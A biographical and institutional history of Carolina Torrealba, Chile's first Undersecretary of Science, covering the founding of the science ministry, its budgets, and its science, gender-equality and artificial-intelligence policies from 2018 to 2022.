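# Carolina Torrealba: from cell biology to Chile's first Undersecretary of Science

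## Training and work in science management, to 2018

Carolina Torrealba Ruiz-Tagle is a Chilean biologist and science administrator. In December 2018 President Sebastián Piñera appointed her the country's first Undersecretary of Science, Technology, Knowledge and Innovation, under the neuroscientist Andrés Couve, the first minister. Chile had no science ministry until a law of August 2018 created one, and Piñera gave Couve and Torrealba the job of building it.

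An undersecretary (*subsecretaria*) is the second-ranking authority of a Chilean ministry and heads its administration. Some ministries have several, but the science ministry has only one, who oversees all of its administration.

### How Chile funded science before 2018

Public money for research used to come from bodies in different ministries. The main one was CONICYT, the national research commission, which belonged to the Ministry of Education and operated under a 1971 statute. A 1981 decree created Fondecyt, Chile's main public fund for individual research projects, including postdoctoral ones. Two Higher Councils governed Fondecyt, one for science and one for technological development.

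The Millennium Science Initiative instead funded whole centres of excellence. It belonged to the Ministry of Economy, as did the state's support for innovation in business. A biologist with a Fondecyt grant and a place in a Millennium centre therefore depended on two ministries, neither of which had science as its main responsibility. Researchers marched in 2017 and 2018 to demand that the government treat science better.

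### What Law 21.105 created

*Crea el Ministerio de Ciencia, Tecnología, Conocimiento e Innovación* (Diario Oficial, 2018), the text of Law 21.105, divided these responsibilities among three ministries. The science ministry received research, research-based innovation, and the training of highly qualified researchers. Business innovation and entrepreneurship stayed with the Ministry of Economy, and the universities stayed with the Ministry of Education. The new minister would therefore oversee research policy but not the universities where much of the research takes place, which is presumably why the law so often mentions the duty to coordinate with other ministries.

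The law separates the design of grant programmes from their execution. The ministry designs the programmes and can set their aims, the conditions for applying and the criteria for judging proposals. A new body, the National Research and Development Agency (ANID), runs the competitions. Its national director awards the grants, but only after an expert committee has put forward a proposal. ANID was to replace CONICYT.

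The law kept Fondecyt but changed its rules. Each year the ministry sets the overall sums for scientific and for technological development, and ANID then holds national competitions judged mainly on the quality of the proposal. The law also added a requirement that grant holders who make money from a patent or similar right resulting from their project repay the whole grant plus 5% of the income, but never more than the right has earned.

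Three layers of planning sit above the grants. A National Council of a president, fourteen councillors and the science minister advises the President of the Republic on a long-term strategy. Each government then writes a science policy for its own term, with an action plan. An interministerial committee of the ministers of science, finance, economy and education helps draft that policy and follows its progress.

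According to the Diario Oficial, the undersecretary is technical secretary of the interministerial committee, and her office provides administrative support to both the committee and the National Council. The ministry's central staff also legally belong to the undersecretariat. The first undersecretary would therefore have to recruit and organise that staff while preparing the meetings at which four ministers sought agreement.

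Most of this did not yet exist in August 2018. The law took effect on publication, but it gave the President a year to set the opening dates of the ministry and ANID and the closing date of CONICYT. It called for five regional secretariats at the start and the rest within ten years of the ministry's opening. The first national science policy was due within six months of the opening.

### A doctorate in cell biology

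Torrealba earned a bachelor's in biology in 2004 and a doctorate in cellular and molecular biology in 2010, both from the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile, one of the country's two leading universities. The dates come from *Carolina Torrealba*, a short biography the Cartier Women's Initiative published when she sat on the jury of its science and technology award.

The subject of her doctoral research is unconfirmed. Neither Cartier nor her later employer, Universidad Andrés Bello, names her thesis topic or mentions a research paper, and no paper in cell biology can be confirmed as hers. She may still have published some, since official biographies of administrators often leave out their laboratory years. The public record of her career effectively begins in 2011, and from then on it covers management and publishing.

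### Fundación Ciencia & Vida, 2011 to 2018

In 2011 she joined the executive committee of Fundación Ciencia & Vida ("Science and Life"), a private non-profit research institute in Santiago. Pablo Valenzuela, a biochemist who had co-founded the Californian biotechnology firm Chiron, set it up in 1996 with Bernardita Méndez and Mario Rosemblatt to connect academic biology with industry. According to its brochure (Fundación Ciencia & Vida, 2018), the institute had 149 people and twelve research groups, working on subjects from cancer immunotherapy to the microbes that help extract copper from ore. Biotechnology companies rented space on the same campus, and the institute ran a doctoral programme in biotechnology with Universidad Andrés Bello, where Torrealba went in 2022.

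The institute was private but relied partly on public grants. CONICYT supported it as a centre of excellence, its scientists held Fondecyt projects, and in its early years it had won funding to set up a Millennium institute. Torrealba spent seven years helping to run an institute that had drawn on all three of the state's main schemes, which was useful preparation for her move soon afterwards to the government side of science funding.

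Her own work there was in communications and what the institute called new or special projects. Fundación Ciencia & Vida's farewell notice, *Carolina Torrealba, Director of Communications and Special Projects* (2018), credits her with leading international scientific networking projects, which it does not name, and with developing programmes in education and scientific culture.

The institute's oldest alliance was with the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), from which it had invited more than 200 professors and graduate students to meetings in Chile since 2005. From 2015 it also organised cell biology courses with the Institut Curie in Paris, taught by eight researchers from each country. A group photograph from December 2013, taken when the institute marked its fifteenth anniversary with its Californian partners, shows Torrealba standing between Susan Desmond-Hellmann of UCSF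 and Mario Rosemblatt. Bruce Alberts, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, is among the seated guests.

It is hard to tell how much of this was her doing. Fundación Ciencia & Vida printed the brochure five months after she left, and names her only in the caption to that photograph. The brochure lists other people as coordinators of the Curie courses. According to the institute, she contributed to the international work, but no particular alliance can be attributed to her.

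Sources also differ slightly on her position at Fundación Ciencia & Vida. The institute described her as a former board member in a February 2019 article, *Carolina Torrealba, Former Member of the Board of our Foundation*. Its own farewell notice, Cartier and Universidad Andrés Bello all place her on the executive committee, which is better supported.

### The publishing house

At the institute, she founded and directed Editorial Ciencia & Vida, a publisher meant to make science part of Chilean culture by mixing it with history and the arts. By 2018 it had published four books and, with the station Radio Beethoven, an audiobook. By then, its titles were in more than 400 public libraries.

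One of the books, which Torrealba edited, is about the Chilean seashore and folds out like an accordion. According to Fundación Ciencia & Vida, one side has illustrations of coastal plants and animals by the artist María José Carmona and texts by the poet Floridor Pérez, and the other has scientific notes on each species and line drawings to colour in. The ecologist Juan Carlos Castilla, who won Chile's National Science Award, was the scientific editor.

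Torrealba was also chief editor of a collection of essays on science that the institute and a commercial publisher, Editorial Catalonia, launched on 30 November 2016. The first title, as the institute reported in *Fundación Ciencia y Vida and Editorial Catalonia launch a new collection* (2016), was *Manifiesto por la Ciencia* ("A Manifesto for Science") by Pablo Astudillo, a young scientist who had helped found Más Ciencia para Chile, a movement for greater public support of research. The book critically analyzes Chile's recent science policy, and the editors offered it as a contribution to the debate about the country's scientific institutions, which Law 21.105 restructured less than two years later.

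The editorial decision to open a popular science series with a polemic about science policy shows that Torrealba was following the argument about institutions well before she held any public office. It doesn't mean she shared Astudillo's views, and her own comment at the launch was mild: the collection "seeks to delight the community with the world of science."

### "Pioneros"

Torrealba also wrote *Pioneros: El inicio de la Biología experimental en Chile* ("Pioneers: The Beginning of Experimental Biology in Chile"), a book that came out of research she led at the institute on the history of Chilean science. It tells the story through biographies of the first experimental biologists in Chile.

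*Developmental Biology in Chile*, a history of the field by the biologists Concha and Signore, cites a 2013 work by Torrealba Ruiz-Tagle on the arrival of the first electron microscope used in the country. Juan de Dios Vial Correa, a microscopist at the Universidad Católica, helped acquire the instrument and put it to use. He and his colleague Luis Izquierdo then studied the fine structure of early rat embryos, and in 1962 they published what Concha and Signore believe to be the first Chilean paper in developmental biology. Given its author and subject, the 2013 work is very probably *Pioneros*. If so, the book covers instruments and laboratories as well as lives, and working scientists have relied on it.

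The Universidad de Chile gave Torrealba the Manuel Montt Prize, in the scientific category, for her work on experimental biology, according to Universidad Andrés Bello's profile of its staff, *UNAB Women Recognized in the «Periodic Table of Women Scientists»* (2025).

According to the same profile, she led the creation of a digital archive of Chilean scientific documents. This is probably the project that Fundación Ciencia & Vida (2017) announced with the National Library of Chile in July 2017, although the announcement does not mention her. The library's website, Memoria Chilena, opened pages of documents and photographs on the scientists Alejandro Lipschütz, Héctor Croxatto, Joaquín Luco and Osvaldo Cori. Lipschütz, the oldest, was born in 1883, and Cori, the youngest, died in 1987, so their lives cover most of the history of modern biology in Chile.

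### What she thought science was for

Very little survives of what Torrealba said in public about science policy before she took office. The most direct statement is in a two-sentence note that the Sociedad de Bioquímica y Biología Molecular de Chile, the country's biochemistry society, posted with a video of her talking about the creation of the ministry. She said Chile needs science for knowledge and identity, but "not at the service of the economy, nor of scientists". The note is undated, but it introduces her only as a doctor of biology from the Universidad Católica and mentions no public post, which suggests that she spoke before May 2018.

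Torrealba's remark was slightly surprising from an executive of an institute with a business park. Ciencia & Vida called science the "entrance door to a knowledge-based economy" and often cited the number of companies and jobs on its campus. Her position fits her own work there much better. Someone who has spent years on biographies of past biologists and a fold-out book of seaweeds and shellfish is likely to think of science first as part of a country's culture. The second half of her remark is more pointed, since much of the pressure for a ministry had come from scientists who wanted more money and better conditions, and she was telling them that the ministry should not exist for their sake.

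Law 21.105 is consistent with Torrealba's view, but also with others. It lists strengthening national and regional identity among the ministry's purposes, and protecting the country's scientific heritage among its duties. It also makes the ministry responsible for tying research more closely to the needs of companies.

### The Millennium Science Initiative and Fundación Chile, 2018

Torrealba left the institute in April 2018, a month after Piñera began his second term, to become executive director of the Millennium Science Initiative, a programme that other scientists competed to get into. It was her first senior post in government. The biochemistry society's *Carolina Torrealba* (2018) records that *El Mercurio*, a national daily, reported the appointment on 9 May.

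She held the post for about seven months, until December. The biographies from Cartier Women's Initiative and Universidad Andrés Bello give her title and dates, and Cartier's also explains what the programme does, but neither credits her with a new competition, a reform or a particular centre. Seven months was a short time to change a programme that funds centres for years. The law that passed midway through her tenure also made the programme's future uncertain, because it allowed the President to move staff from the Ministry of Economy's undersecretariat, as well as from CONICYT, into the new science ministry.

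In July 2018 she took on a second public role when she joined the board of Fundación Chile as a representative of the State. Fundación Chile is a private non-profit corporation that promotes innovation and builds international networks to deal with the country's problems. She stayed on the board after Piñera chose her for the ministry that December.

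## Appointment and the creation of the ministry, December 2018 to early 2020

Law 21.105 was published in August 2018, and the government at first expected to name a minister within weeks. SBBMCH, the biochemistry society, reported four candidates: the astronomers Mario Hamuy and Mónica Rubio, the engineer Álvaro Fischer and the economist Hernán Cheyre. Rubio and Cheyre were the front-runners, and an announcement was due by early September. Piñera did not name a minister until December, and he chose none of the four.

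The Sociedad de Biología de Chile reported that he presented Couve and Torrealba on the morning of 17 December in the Patio de los Naranjos, a courtyard of the presidential palace, La Moneda. Couve was 49, a professor at the Universidad de Chile and a past president of the Chilean Society for Cell Biology. According to The Santiago Times, he had been active in the debate about creating the ministry.

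Couve and Torrealba had both studied biology at the Universidad Católica and earned doctorates in cell biology. Couve had led the Millennium Institute of Biomedical Neuroscience, and Torrealba had spent the previous seven months directing the programme behind the Millennium institutes, so they had very probably dealt with each other already.

Researchers welcomed the choice, although weeks earlier they had warned Piñera about the dangers of his "surprise" cuts to science funding. Chemistry World's *Long awaited head installed at Chile's new science ministry* described them as hopeful. Piñera said that day that Chile needed the ministry to face the technological revolution and achieve development. His statement contrasted with Torrealba's earlier remark that science should not be at the service of the economy.

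### When she took office

Sources date the start of Torrealba's term to December 2018, September 2019 or October 2019. Piñera named her in December 2018, but she was not formally appointed until *Nombra Subsecretaria de Ciencia, Tecnología, Conocimiento e Innovación a Doña Carolina Torrealba* (Diario Oficial, 2019). Piñera and Couve signed that decree on 6 September 2019, and it took effect on 9 September. The ministry began operating on 1 October.

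Piñera probably could not formally appoint Torrealba sooner because her post did not yet exist. The appointment decree cites another decree, published only in September 2019, that set the undersecretariat's permanent posts.

Under the decree, she was to start work without waiting for it to be approved. The Comptroller General, who checks the legality of government acts, approved it on 7 October but noted that the ministry had not stated her salary grade. The official gazette published the decree on 26 November, from a copy that Torrealba had certified as undersecretary.

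Couve and Torrealba also started work before the ministry legally opened. It gave its first public account on 30 May 2019, four months before the opening, according to the ministry's *Cuenta Pública Participativa* (2021), a later account in the same series. The ministry spent only about 658 million pesos that year, 420 million of it on staff, according to *Serie Histórica Años 2016*, a table from Dipres, the government's budget office. Its budget for 2020 was in the hundreds of billions of pesos.

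### Assembling the ministry

Most of the ministry came from parts of other institutions. The Subsecretaría de Ciencia's first management report, *Balance de Gestión Integral Año 2019*, describes how the new authorities combined them.

They began with the staff, preparing two decrees with force of law together with the ministries of Education and Economy. A Chilean president issues such decrees under powers delegated by Congress. One set the permanent posts of the undersecretariat, and the other set those of ANID.

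The officials also had to decide which programmes should move. In March 2019 Piñera announced that the Ministry of Economy's innovation division would join the undersecretariat in 2020. The officials followed the law in dividing its work, and technology transfer and the promotion of a scientific culture went to the science ministry along with research. The division's staff became the core of a policy division, which would also check whether other public bodies kept their commitments in the national science policy.

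Explora, a programme that CONICYT had created in 1995 to bring science to schools and the public, moved to the ministry on 1 January 2020 and became its Science and Society Division. The division had a second branch, Ciencia Pública, for science in cultural and public spaces. Torrealba, who had published popular science books, headed the administration responsible for the state's main outreach programme.

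Before the transfer, Couve and Torrealba had taken part in events that the undersecretariat organised with CONICYT. The largest was the first Festival de la Ciencia, from 4 to 13 October 2019, which drew about 13,000 people in the Santiago region to open laboratories, plays, talks in the metro and projections on the walls of La Moneda. Five days after it closed, when the new ministry was less than three weeks old, mass protests over inequality and living costs broke out in Santiago and spread across the country.

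CONICYT, by far the largest part of the new ministry, became ANID on 1 January 2020, after 52 years. According to ANID's *Balance de Gestión Integral Año 2019*, CONICYT managed about 12,000 projects and scholarships in 2019, its last year, and ran around 60 competitions. It received 14,418 applications and funded 4,099. It spent 95.2% of its budget of 358 billion pesos.

In the conversion, ANID regrouped the 14 separately managed programmes it had inherited into five subdirectorates by type of support: training of researchers, individual research, research by groups and centres, applied research, and networks and the visibility of knowledge. It also took in the Millennium Science Initiative and a technology unit from Corfo, the state's economic development agency. Torrealba had left the Millennium programme a year before it came under her new ministry. A biologist could now apply to one agency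 for both a Fondecyt grant and Millennium funding.

The undersecretariat was still small at the end of 2019, with 34 staff, 21 of them women, and nine more people working for fees. Only about a quarter of the 34 held permanent posts. It formally had four divisions, but the staff for two of them (policy, and science and society) had not yet arrived from the Ministry of Economy and CONICYT. It worked out of La Moneda while it looked for a building.

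### Five regional offices

Chile has 16 regions, and most of its research happens in and around Santiago. The ministry grouped the regions into five "macrozones" to open its first five regional secretariats, each headed by a secretary who represents the ministry there. A decree of 3 December 2019 placed the offices in the regional capitals of Antofagasta, Valparaíso, Biobío, Los Ríos and Magallanes.

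By the end of 2019 the government had named all of the five secretaries except the northern one. The offices in Concepción and Valdivia had one professional each. MinCiencia's closing report, *Primer Ministerio de Ciencia, Tecnología, Conocimiento e Innovación 2019–2022*, dates the installation of all five to 17 January 2020. By April 2021 all five secretaries were women: Daniela Barría, María José Escobar, Paulina Assmann, Olga Barbosa and Pamela Santibáñez.

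The rules for the ministry's internal structure took the longest. Piñera's government dated the decree that set them 30 March 2020, but the gazette did not publish it until 19 November (Diario Oficial, *Aprueba reglamento que determina la estructura interna del Ministerio de Ciencia*, 2020). MinCiencia says the decree came into force on 10 November, nine days before publication, but that date is probably a mistake.

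### Who did what

The undersecretariat's report describes setting up the ministry as one of the main tasks of "the authorities" in 2019, meaning Couve and Torrealba together. No source credits Torrealba alone with a transfer, a regional appointment or the design of ANID.

The better argument for giving Torrealba a large share of the credit is that hiring people, finding offices and moving teams between budgets is administration, which was her job. She probably directed much of it, but that is an inference from her position, and Piñera and Couve signed the legal acts.

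Couve was the more visible of the two. He represented the ministry at COP25, the UN climate conference of December 2019, and answered the public's questions at the ministry's annual account. When the pair presented a new advisory council of eight specialists in September 2020, Mediabanco quoted only him. Couve chaired the council, which was to review the ministry's policies and help choose the expert committees for ANID's competitions.

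### The 2020 budget

For 2020, the government drew up a single budget for science for the first time. The money had previously been spread across ministries. The undersecretariat reported that projected spending would rise 6.2% over the 2019 budget law, about twice the 3% real growth planned for total public spending. After the protest over cuts in late 2018, this looked like a success for the new ministry.

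The increase was gone by the end of the year. Dipres' *Informe de Ejecución Trimestral Periodo 2020* shows that the undersecretariat started with 126.6 billion pesos, lost more than a fifth of it and spent 97.4 billion. About 90 billion of that was transferred to other bodies, and less than 4 billion went to its own staff.

| 2020 budget, billions of pesos | Initial | Revised | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
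| Undersecretariat, total | 126.6 | 98.7 | −22% |
| Of which: innovation, science and technology fund | 112.3 | 87.4 | −22% |
| Of which: the undersecretariat's own programme | 13.7 | 10.8 | −21% |
| ANID | 367.9 | 354.5 | −4% |

According to Dipres' accounts, nearly nine-tenths of the undersecretariat's loss fell on the innovation fund. ANID, which pays for most grants and scholarships, fared much better, but Dipres records that it received only 324 billion pesos by the end of the year.

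Adding the two totals overstates the ministry's size, because money passes from one body to the other. The combined budget fell by roughly 8% if one simply adds the two, or 7% if one leaves out the transfers ANID received. A cut of about 6% is enough to cancel the 6.2% rise, so the ministry very probably ended 2020 with less than the 2019 budget law had assigned to the same work.

The pandemic accounts for at least some of this. The Ministry of Finance ordered austerity across the government on 9 April 2020. MinCiencia cited the order in explaining why it had hired no services for that month's public account.

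### The first national science policy

With six months to produce a national policy, the team wrote a base document, consulted on it, and then drafted the final text in the first quarter of 2020.

The consultation consisted of working tables in Santiago and the macrozones, technical meetings, and groups that people organised themselves and reported through a website. 1,027 people took part, 43% of them women. They came from 13 of Chile's 16 regions and included Chileans living in Britain and the United States. The undersecretariat's list does not include Arica y Parinacota, Tarapacá or Atacama, all in the north, where the ministry was also slowest to name a secretary.

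The policy has four axes:

- **Links with society:** making science part of ordinary culture and of schooling.
- **Future:** helping the state to anticipate change. This axis includes a climate change observatory, a foundation to manage astronomical data, and the AI policy that Piñera had ordered.
- **Strengthening the system:** research, technology, innovation, training, equipment and the regions.
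- **Institutional capacities:** modernising ANID, collecting better statistics and bringing scientific evidence into government.

The policy's diagnosis was blunt for an official text. It described Chilean research as productive and of good quality, but the system around it as small, fragmented, centralised and without strategic direction. The first axis has a different tone, expressing hope for a country of people who are curious, critical and "open to wonder and beauty", and for science as a source of national identity. This is close to what Torrealba had said and published before she took office. She may have influenced it, but the policy lists no drafters, and the idea could equally have come from Couve or the consultation.

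Of the 114 initiatives in the accompanying action plan, 70 continued existing work, 17 modified or strengthened it, and 27 were new. The policy provided no funding. Its second article left each institution to pay for its part out of its own annual budget, and those budgets were shrinking in 2020.

The interministerial committee agreed the policy and its action plan on 16 March 2020, and Piñera and Couve signed Decree 4, which approved the policy, on 31 March, just inside the six-month limit. The gazette published the decree only on 27 October, as Diario Oficial's *Aprueba "Política Nacional de Ciencia, Tecnología, Conocimiento e Innovación"* (2020), and the public launch followed two days later. This is why ministry documents date the policy to either March or October 2020. The action plan, which covered 2020 to 2022, needed a separate resolution for formal approval. The ministry issued it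 on 15 January 2021, after the first of the plan's three years had ended, and published it ten days later in Diario Oficial's *Aprueba Plan de Acción para la Implementación de la Política Nacional* (2021).

Torrealba's name appears on the decree only where she certifies the copy, but her post gave her a larger role in the procedure, as technical secretary of the interministerial committee.

### Criticism and the ministry's answer

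Fundación Progresa's *Propuestas Progresistas para el Desarrollo de la Ciencia y la Innovación* set out proposals for a future left-of-centre government. It called the creation of the ministry the greatest advance so far towards better conditions for science, but objected to nearly everything surrounding it.

Progresa's main complaint was about funding. Citing the academics Andrés Zahler and Rodrigo Balbontín, it put the 2021 budget for science, technology and innovation 9.2% below 2020 and almost 18% below 2018 in real terms. Funds for innovation had fallen by 43% since 2018. The science ministry was not responsible for all of these cuts, because the figures include entrepreneurship, part of which had stayed with the Ministry of Economy. But the budget office's accounts for 2020 also show cuts, and the innovation fund was again cut the most.

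Progresa also thought the policy was too short-sighted, because it covered only one government's term, and too weak on the regions, because it stated the problem but made no concrete proposals.

The closest thing to a reply is Couve's introduction to the closing report. He wrote that the ministry had fully set up the new institutions in little more than three years, despite the protests and the pandemic, and had drawn up long-term plans with public participation. He called the work of the five regional offices a political priority but did not discuss the overall budget. The ministry had been more candid in April 2021, when it listed investment first among the "great challenges" still pending.

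Progresa was right about money, but Couve has the stronger argument about institutions. The ministry, ANID and the regional offices were all working by early 2020, on a schedule that left little room for delay.

The complaint about short-term policy is better directed at the law, which leaves longer-term strategy to the National Council. The government did not form that council until 1 December 2021, about three months before Piñera left office. His successor's government approved its own policy in a decree of February 2024, Diario Oficial's *Aprueba "Política Nacional de Ciencia, Tecnología, Conocimiento e Innovación"* (2024), which repealed Decree 4.

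## Policies in office, 2020 to 2022: the pandemic, gender equality and artificial intelligence

Chile confirmed its first case of COVID-19 on 3 March 2020, five months after the science ministry opened. The pandemic continued for the rest of Torrealba's term, during which the ministry produced two more national policies, one on gender equality in science and one on artificial intelligence. Torrealba helped write the gender policy but not the AI policy.

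### The pandemic

On 14 March 2020 the Ministerio de Ciencia began to bring researchers and laboratories into a network to support the government's pandemic response, according to the ministry's closing report. University research laboratories could then run diagnostic tests. In 2021 the ministry's southern office and the Ministry of Health added five laboratories in three regions to the network.

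On 9 April 2020 the science ministry opened a public database of official COVID-19 figures. The Ministry of Health supplied the figures, and the science ministry put them into a standard format that researchers could analyse. Couve later called the database a world-class example.

The ministry also worked on vaccines, with a plan to use Chilean researchers' experience of clinical trials to secure timely supplies. It coordinated the universities and public institutions that sequenced the virus for the Ministry of Health's programme to track variants, and supported 63 research projects on COVID-19. Its regional office in the centre-south reported to local authorities on traces of the virus in wastewater.

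No particular part of the pandemic response can safely be attributed to Torrealba. Ministerio de Ciencia's *Balance de Gestión Integral Año 2021*, a management report whose summary she signed, credits the vaccine strategy, the sequencing group and the database to the undersecretariat, which she headed. But the report does not name her as the leader of any of the three, and Couve describes the same work as the ministry's.

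### The diagnosis of 2019

The gender policy began earlier, and Torrealba was involved from the start. Between July 2019 and March 2020, the ministry met with more than 200 women researchers to discuss the obstacles they faced. She led the meetings in Santiago, and the regional secretaries led the others. The first meeting took place before her formal appointment in September 2019.

Law 21.105 already required the ministry to promote equal participation of women and men in science. CONICYT had adopted a gender policy for its own work in 2015 and revised it in 2017, and the new ministry started from that policy.

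According to the Subsecretaría de Ciencia, women earned 56% of undergraduate degrees and 49% of postgraduate degrees in 2019, but led only 25% of the projects that won Fondecyt grants and 17% of the country's centres of excellence. They made up 10% of the Chilean Academy of Sciences. Women's share falls at every step, but the figures cover different generations. Some of the gap at the top reflects how few women entered science decades ago, though the figures alone don't measure how much.

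On 24 January 2020, Couve, Torrealba and Aisén Etcheverry, the director of ANID, presented a roadmap for a national policy at the Instituto Nacional, a famous state school in Santiago that admitted only boys at the time. The roadmap's three lines of work were measuring the gaps, widening access and participation, and changing the culture of research.

In June 2020 the ministry set up a Council for Gender Equality to advise on the policy and follow its progress. Torrealba chaired it as undersecretary. Its members included specialists from several fields and two undersecretaries from the Ministry of Women.

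### The consultation

The ministry then held an online public consultation from 17 December 2020 to 24 January 2021. It drew 1,550 people, who wrote 5,868 answers to four open questions. Analysts sorted the answers using language-processing software, and the ministry published the raw data so others could check the results.

In the Ministry of Science's *Consulta Pública para la Política de Igualdad de Género en CTCI* (CTCI is the Spanish abbreviation for science, technology, knowledge and innovation), 93% of participants favoured a gender policy. This figure deserves some caution because people chose whether to take part, as the ministry noted, and were asked why Chile *needs* such a policy. People who thought it didn't need one had little reason to respond.

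The participants were also 70% women and 23% men. But even with equal numbers of each, opposition to a policy would have been only around 7%, because 2% of the women and 12% of the men opposed one.

The consultation was more useful as a source of proposals. Participants asked for gender quotas, assessment that hides applicants' identities, support with motherhood and care, and changes in schooling. Because the form was meant for adults, two youth organisations, Tremendas and AMUJI, held separate discussions with 135 girls and adolescents in April 2021. Chile's embassies collected examples of policies from 29 countries.

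### "50/50 para el 2030"

Piñera and Couve signed the decree approving the policy on 30 June 2021, and Piñera presented the policy the next day to the United Nations' Generation Equality Forum, held in Paris. The official gazette, Diario Oficial, published the decree in September as *Aprueba Política Nacional de Igualdad de Género en Ciencia, Tecnología, Conocimiento* (2021).

The policy has four objectives:

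- To encourage curiosity about science in girls and boys from an early age, free of stereotypes, and to close the digital gap for girls and women.
- To make universities, research centres and technology companies more inclusive, with more women in senior posts and no tolerance of harassment.
- To improve the state's data on women in science and adapt its grant programmes.
- To fund research on gender inequality itself, and make researchers take sex and gender into account where they affect the results.

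Ministerio de Ciencia's *50/50 para el 2030* (2021), the published edition of the policy, justifies it on grounds of fairness, talent and research quality. A small research system has little talent to waste. As an example of the quality problem, doctors still diagnose heart attacks the same way in both sexes, although the symptoms differ.

The argument from quality is partly well founded, since a medical study that leaves out women can mislead doctors who treat them. The ministry also presented it as established that more diverse teams do better science and are more productive, but the support for this broader claim is thin. It rests on two works from 2013, one by Campbell and colleagues on scientific working groups and one by Hoogendoorn and colleagues on business teams.

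The ministry admitted that it knew little about harassment. Feminist protests had spread through Chilean universities from April 2018 and brought many complaints to light, but nobody had systematically studied harassment in Chilean research. The policy therefore relied on figures from Spain and the United States.

An action plan of more than 30 measures came with the policy. Ministerio de Ciencia's *Plan de Acción para la Igualdad de Género en Ciencia, Tecnología, Conocimiento* (2021) sets out who was to carry out each one and when. These were among the main ones:

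| Measure | Responsible | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year grants for universities to close their gender gaps | Science ministry and ANID | Applications May to July 2021 |
| Leadership training for women in research | Science ministry | First 60 women to finish in January 2022 |
| Extra time on grants for women who have a child during a project, in 26 funding schemes | Science ministry and ANID | 2019–2022 |
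| Gender as a tie-breaker between applicants, in 11 programmes | Science ministry and ANID | 2019–2022 |
| Trial of blind assessment in a Fondecyt competition for new researchers | ANID | 2020–2022 |
| Mentoring in science and technology for schoolgirls | Ministry of Women | 2021–2022 |
| Internet access for about 2,586 schools that had none | Ministry of Education | 2021–2030 |

Blind assessment works in two stages. Reviewers first judge the project's quality without seeing who proposed it or from which institution, and only then see the applicant's identity. This guards against prejudice about universities as well as about women.

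Several of the measures were not new; ANID, for example, had begun to change its competition rules in 2019. The school internet project would serve boys as much as girls. Like the first national science policy, the plan gathered existing work under one title and added to it.

The largest new item was the fund for universities, worth 10.5 billion pesos, or roughly US$14 million at the time. Spread evenly over three years, that would be about 1% of ANID's budget each year. The new items also included 2.25 billion pesos for research on gender and 2.4 billion for technology to reduce the effects of inequality.

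ANID was cautious about quotas in the plan. It promised "active and persistent" efforts to balance its assessment panels, but warned that forcing parity in fields with very few women could harm those women, presumably because they would have had to review a large share of the proposals. Despite the plan's title, none of its four objectives includes a numerical target. The stated aim for 2030 is equal opportunity and treatment, which is much harder to check than a 50% share.

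### Torrealba's part in the gender policy

The records connect Torrealba more closely with this policy than with any other. She chaired the council, led the Santiago meetings, and is one of six people whom the Ministerio de Ciencia lists under general coordination and drafting, along with Allan Bortnic, Olga Barbosa, Rodrigo Durán, Rodrigo Pérez and Virginia Garretón. It is not known who wrote which passage, but an undersecretary's name on a list of drafters is a stronger sign of personal work than her signature on a decree.

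At the policy's presentation, which Radio Sol covered, Torrealba described closing the gap as a challenge for the whole country and explained the fund for universities. She said that, of all the changes the research system needed, this one would perhaps do the most for knowledge and for Chile's competitiveness. Despite her earlier remark about science and the economy, she was evidently willing to use an economic argument when it helped a cause she cared about.

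The ministry commissioned biographies of ten Chilean women who had contributed to science and technology, a project similar in method to Torrealba's earlier book *Pioneros*. The idea may well have been hers, although no source confirms it.

### Later results

The quickest visible change came in Startup Ciencia, a grant programme for research-based companies. In 2021 the ministry offered to pay a larger share of the costs of projects that women led, or in which they owned much of the company. The proportion of winning projects led by women rose from 11% to 33% in a year. Because the number of grants also doubled, to 45, the number of projects led by women rose from two or three to about fifteen. The incentive probably helped, but one year of results from a small programme is weak evidence of that.

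Semanario Local reported that women's share in research as a whole rose from 37.7% in 2021 to 40.4% in 2022, an increase of about 1,500 women. Its figures came from the Ministerio de Ciencia's *Cuarta Radiografía de Género en Ciencia, Tecnología, Conocimiento e Innovación* (2025), the fourth in a series of reports due every year under the action plan.

The same ministry report also includes a lower figure, based on the indicator that the OECD uses to compare countries. By that measure, women were 35.8% of Chile's researchers in 2022, almost exactly the average of the countries compared (Universidad Central, 2022). The 35.8% and 40.4% figures measure different things, and neither should be compared with the 34% in the 2021 policy without knowing how the ministry calculated that figure. The rise to 40.4% also came too soon for a policy from mid-2021 to have contributed much.

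The evidence for the individual rules is better. According to Semanario Local, blind assessment, allowances for maternity and the tie-breakers have measurably reduced bias in ANID's competitions. Women are still scarcer in larger projects, because fair assessment of proposals doesn't help those who have already had to leave research.

The policy remained in place after the change of government. In December 2024, President Gabriel Boric's science ministry presented an updated version with 85 measures (Semanario Local, 2024) and described it as the continuation of a state policy. Torrealba's team had written into the original plan that each government should revise it at least once.

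### The National AI Policy

In August 2019, shortly before the ministry opened, Piñera ordered it to prepare a national strategy on artificial intelligence. Andrea Rodríguez, a computer scientist on the policy's expert committee, traces the idea partly to the Senate commission on the challenges of the future, which had concluded that Chile needed a strategy. Ministerio de Ciencia's *Consulta Pública de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021) argues that AI was a general-purpose technology that would affect the country's culture and economy, and that the state should prepare for it.

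The mass protests broke out two months after Piñera's order, and the pandemic followed. The ministry did not release a draft for public consultation until 15 December 2020, sixteen months after the order. The consultation closed on 27 January 2021, so it ran over almost the same dates as the one on gender.

A committee of twelve experts advised the drafters. It included the computer scientist Marcelo Arenas, the lawyer Alberto Cerda, the economist Raphael Bergoeing and Etcheverry of ANID. The ministry counted more than 8,000 participants in the whole process, but that total includes people who attended talks and online events. Far fewer probably commented on the text.

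The decree approving the policy is dated 20 September 2021. Couve launched the policy on 28 October at the Cerro Calán observatory in Santiago, and the Diario Oficial published the decree on 3 December as *Aprueba Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021).

The policy was meant to guide the country for ten years and has three axes. The first, enabling factors, covers the trained people, computing and network infrastructure, and data that AI depends on. The second is the development and use of AI in research, companies and the state. The third covers ethics, regulation, and social and economic effects. An accompanying plan contained 70 priority actions and 185 initiatives, with 26 billion pesos of public investment.

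On ethics, the policy called for AI that serves people's well-being and respects human rights. It also aimed to help citizens understand the technology's risks and advantages and join the debate about its consequences. On regulation, it sought clear rules that let AI develop while protecting fundamental rights, and more transparency about how algorithms reach decisions. It also covered AI's effects on jobs, consumers, intellectual property and cybersecurity.

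All this was guidance and placed no new legal duties on companies. Boric's government later promoted a bill to regulate AI systems. *Traspaso de Gobierno 2022-2026*, the Ministerio de Ciencia's handover report, has a chapter on the bill.

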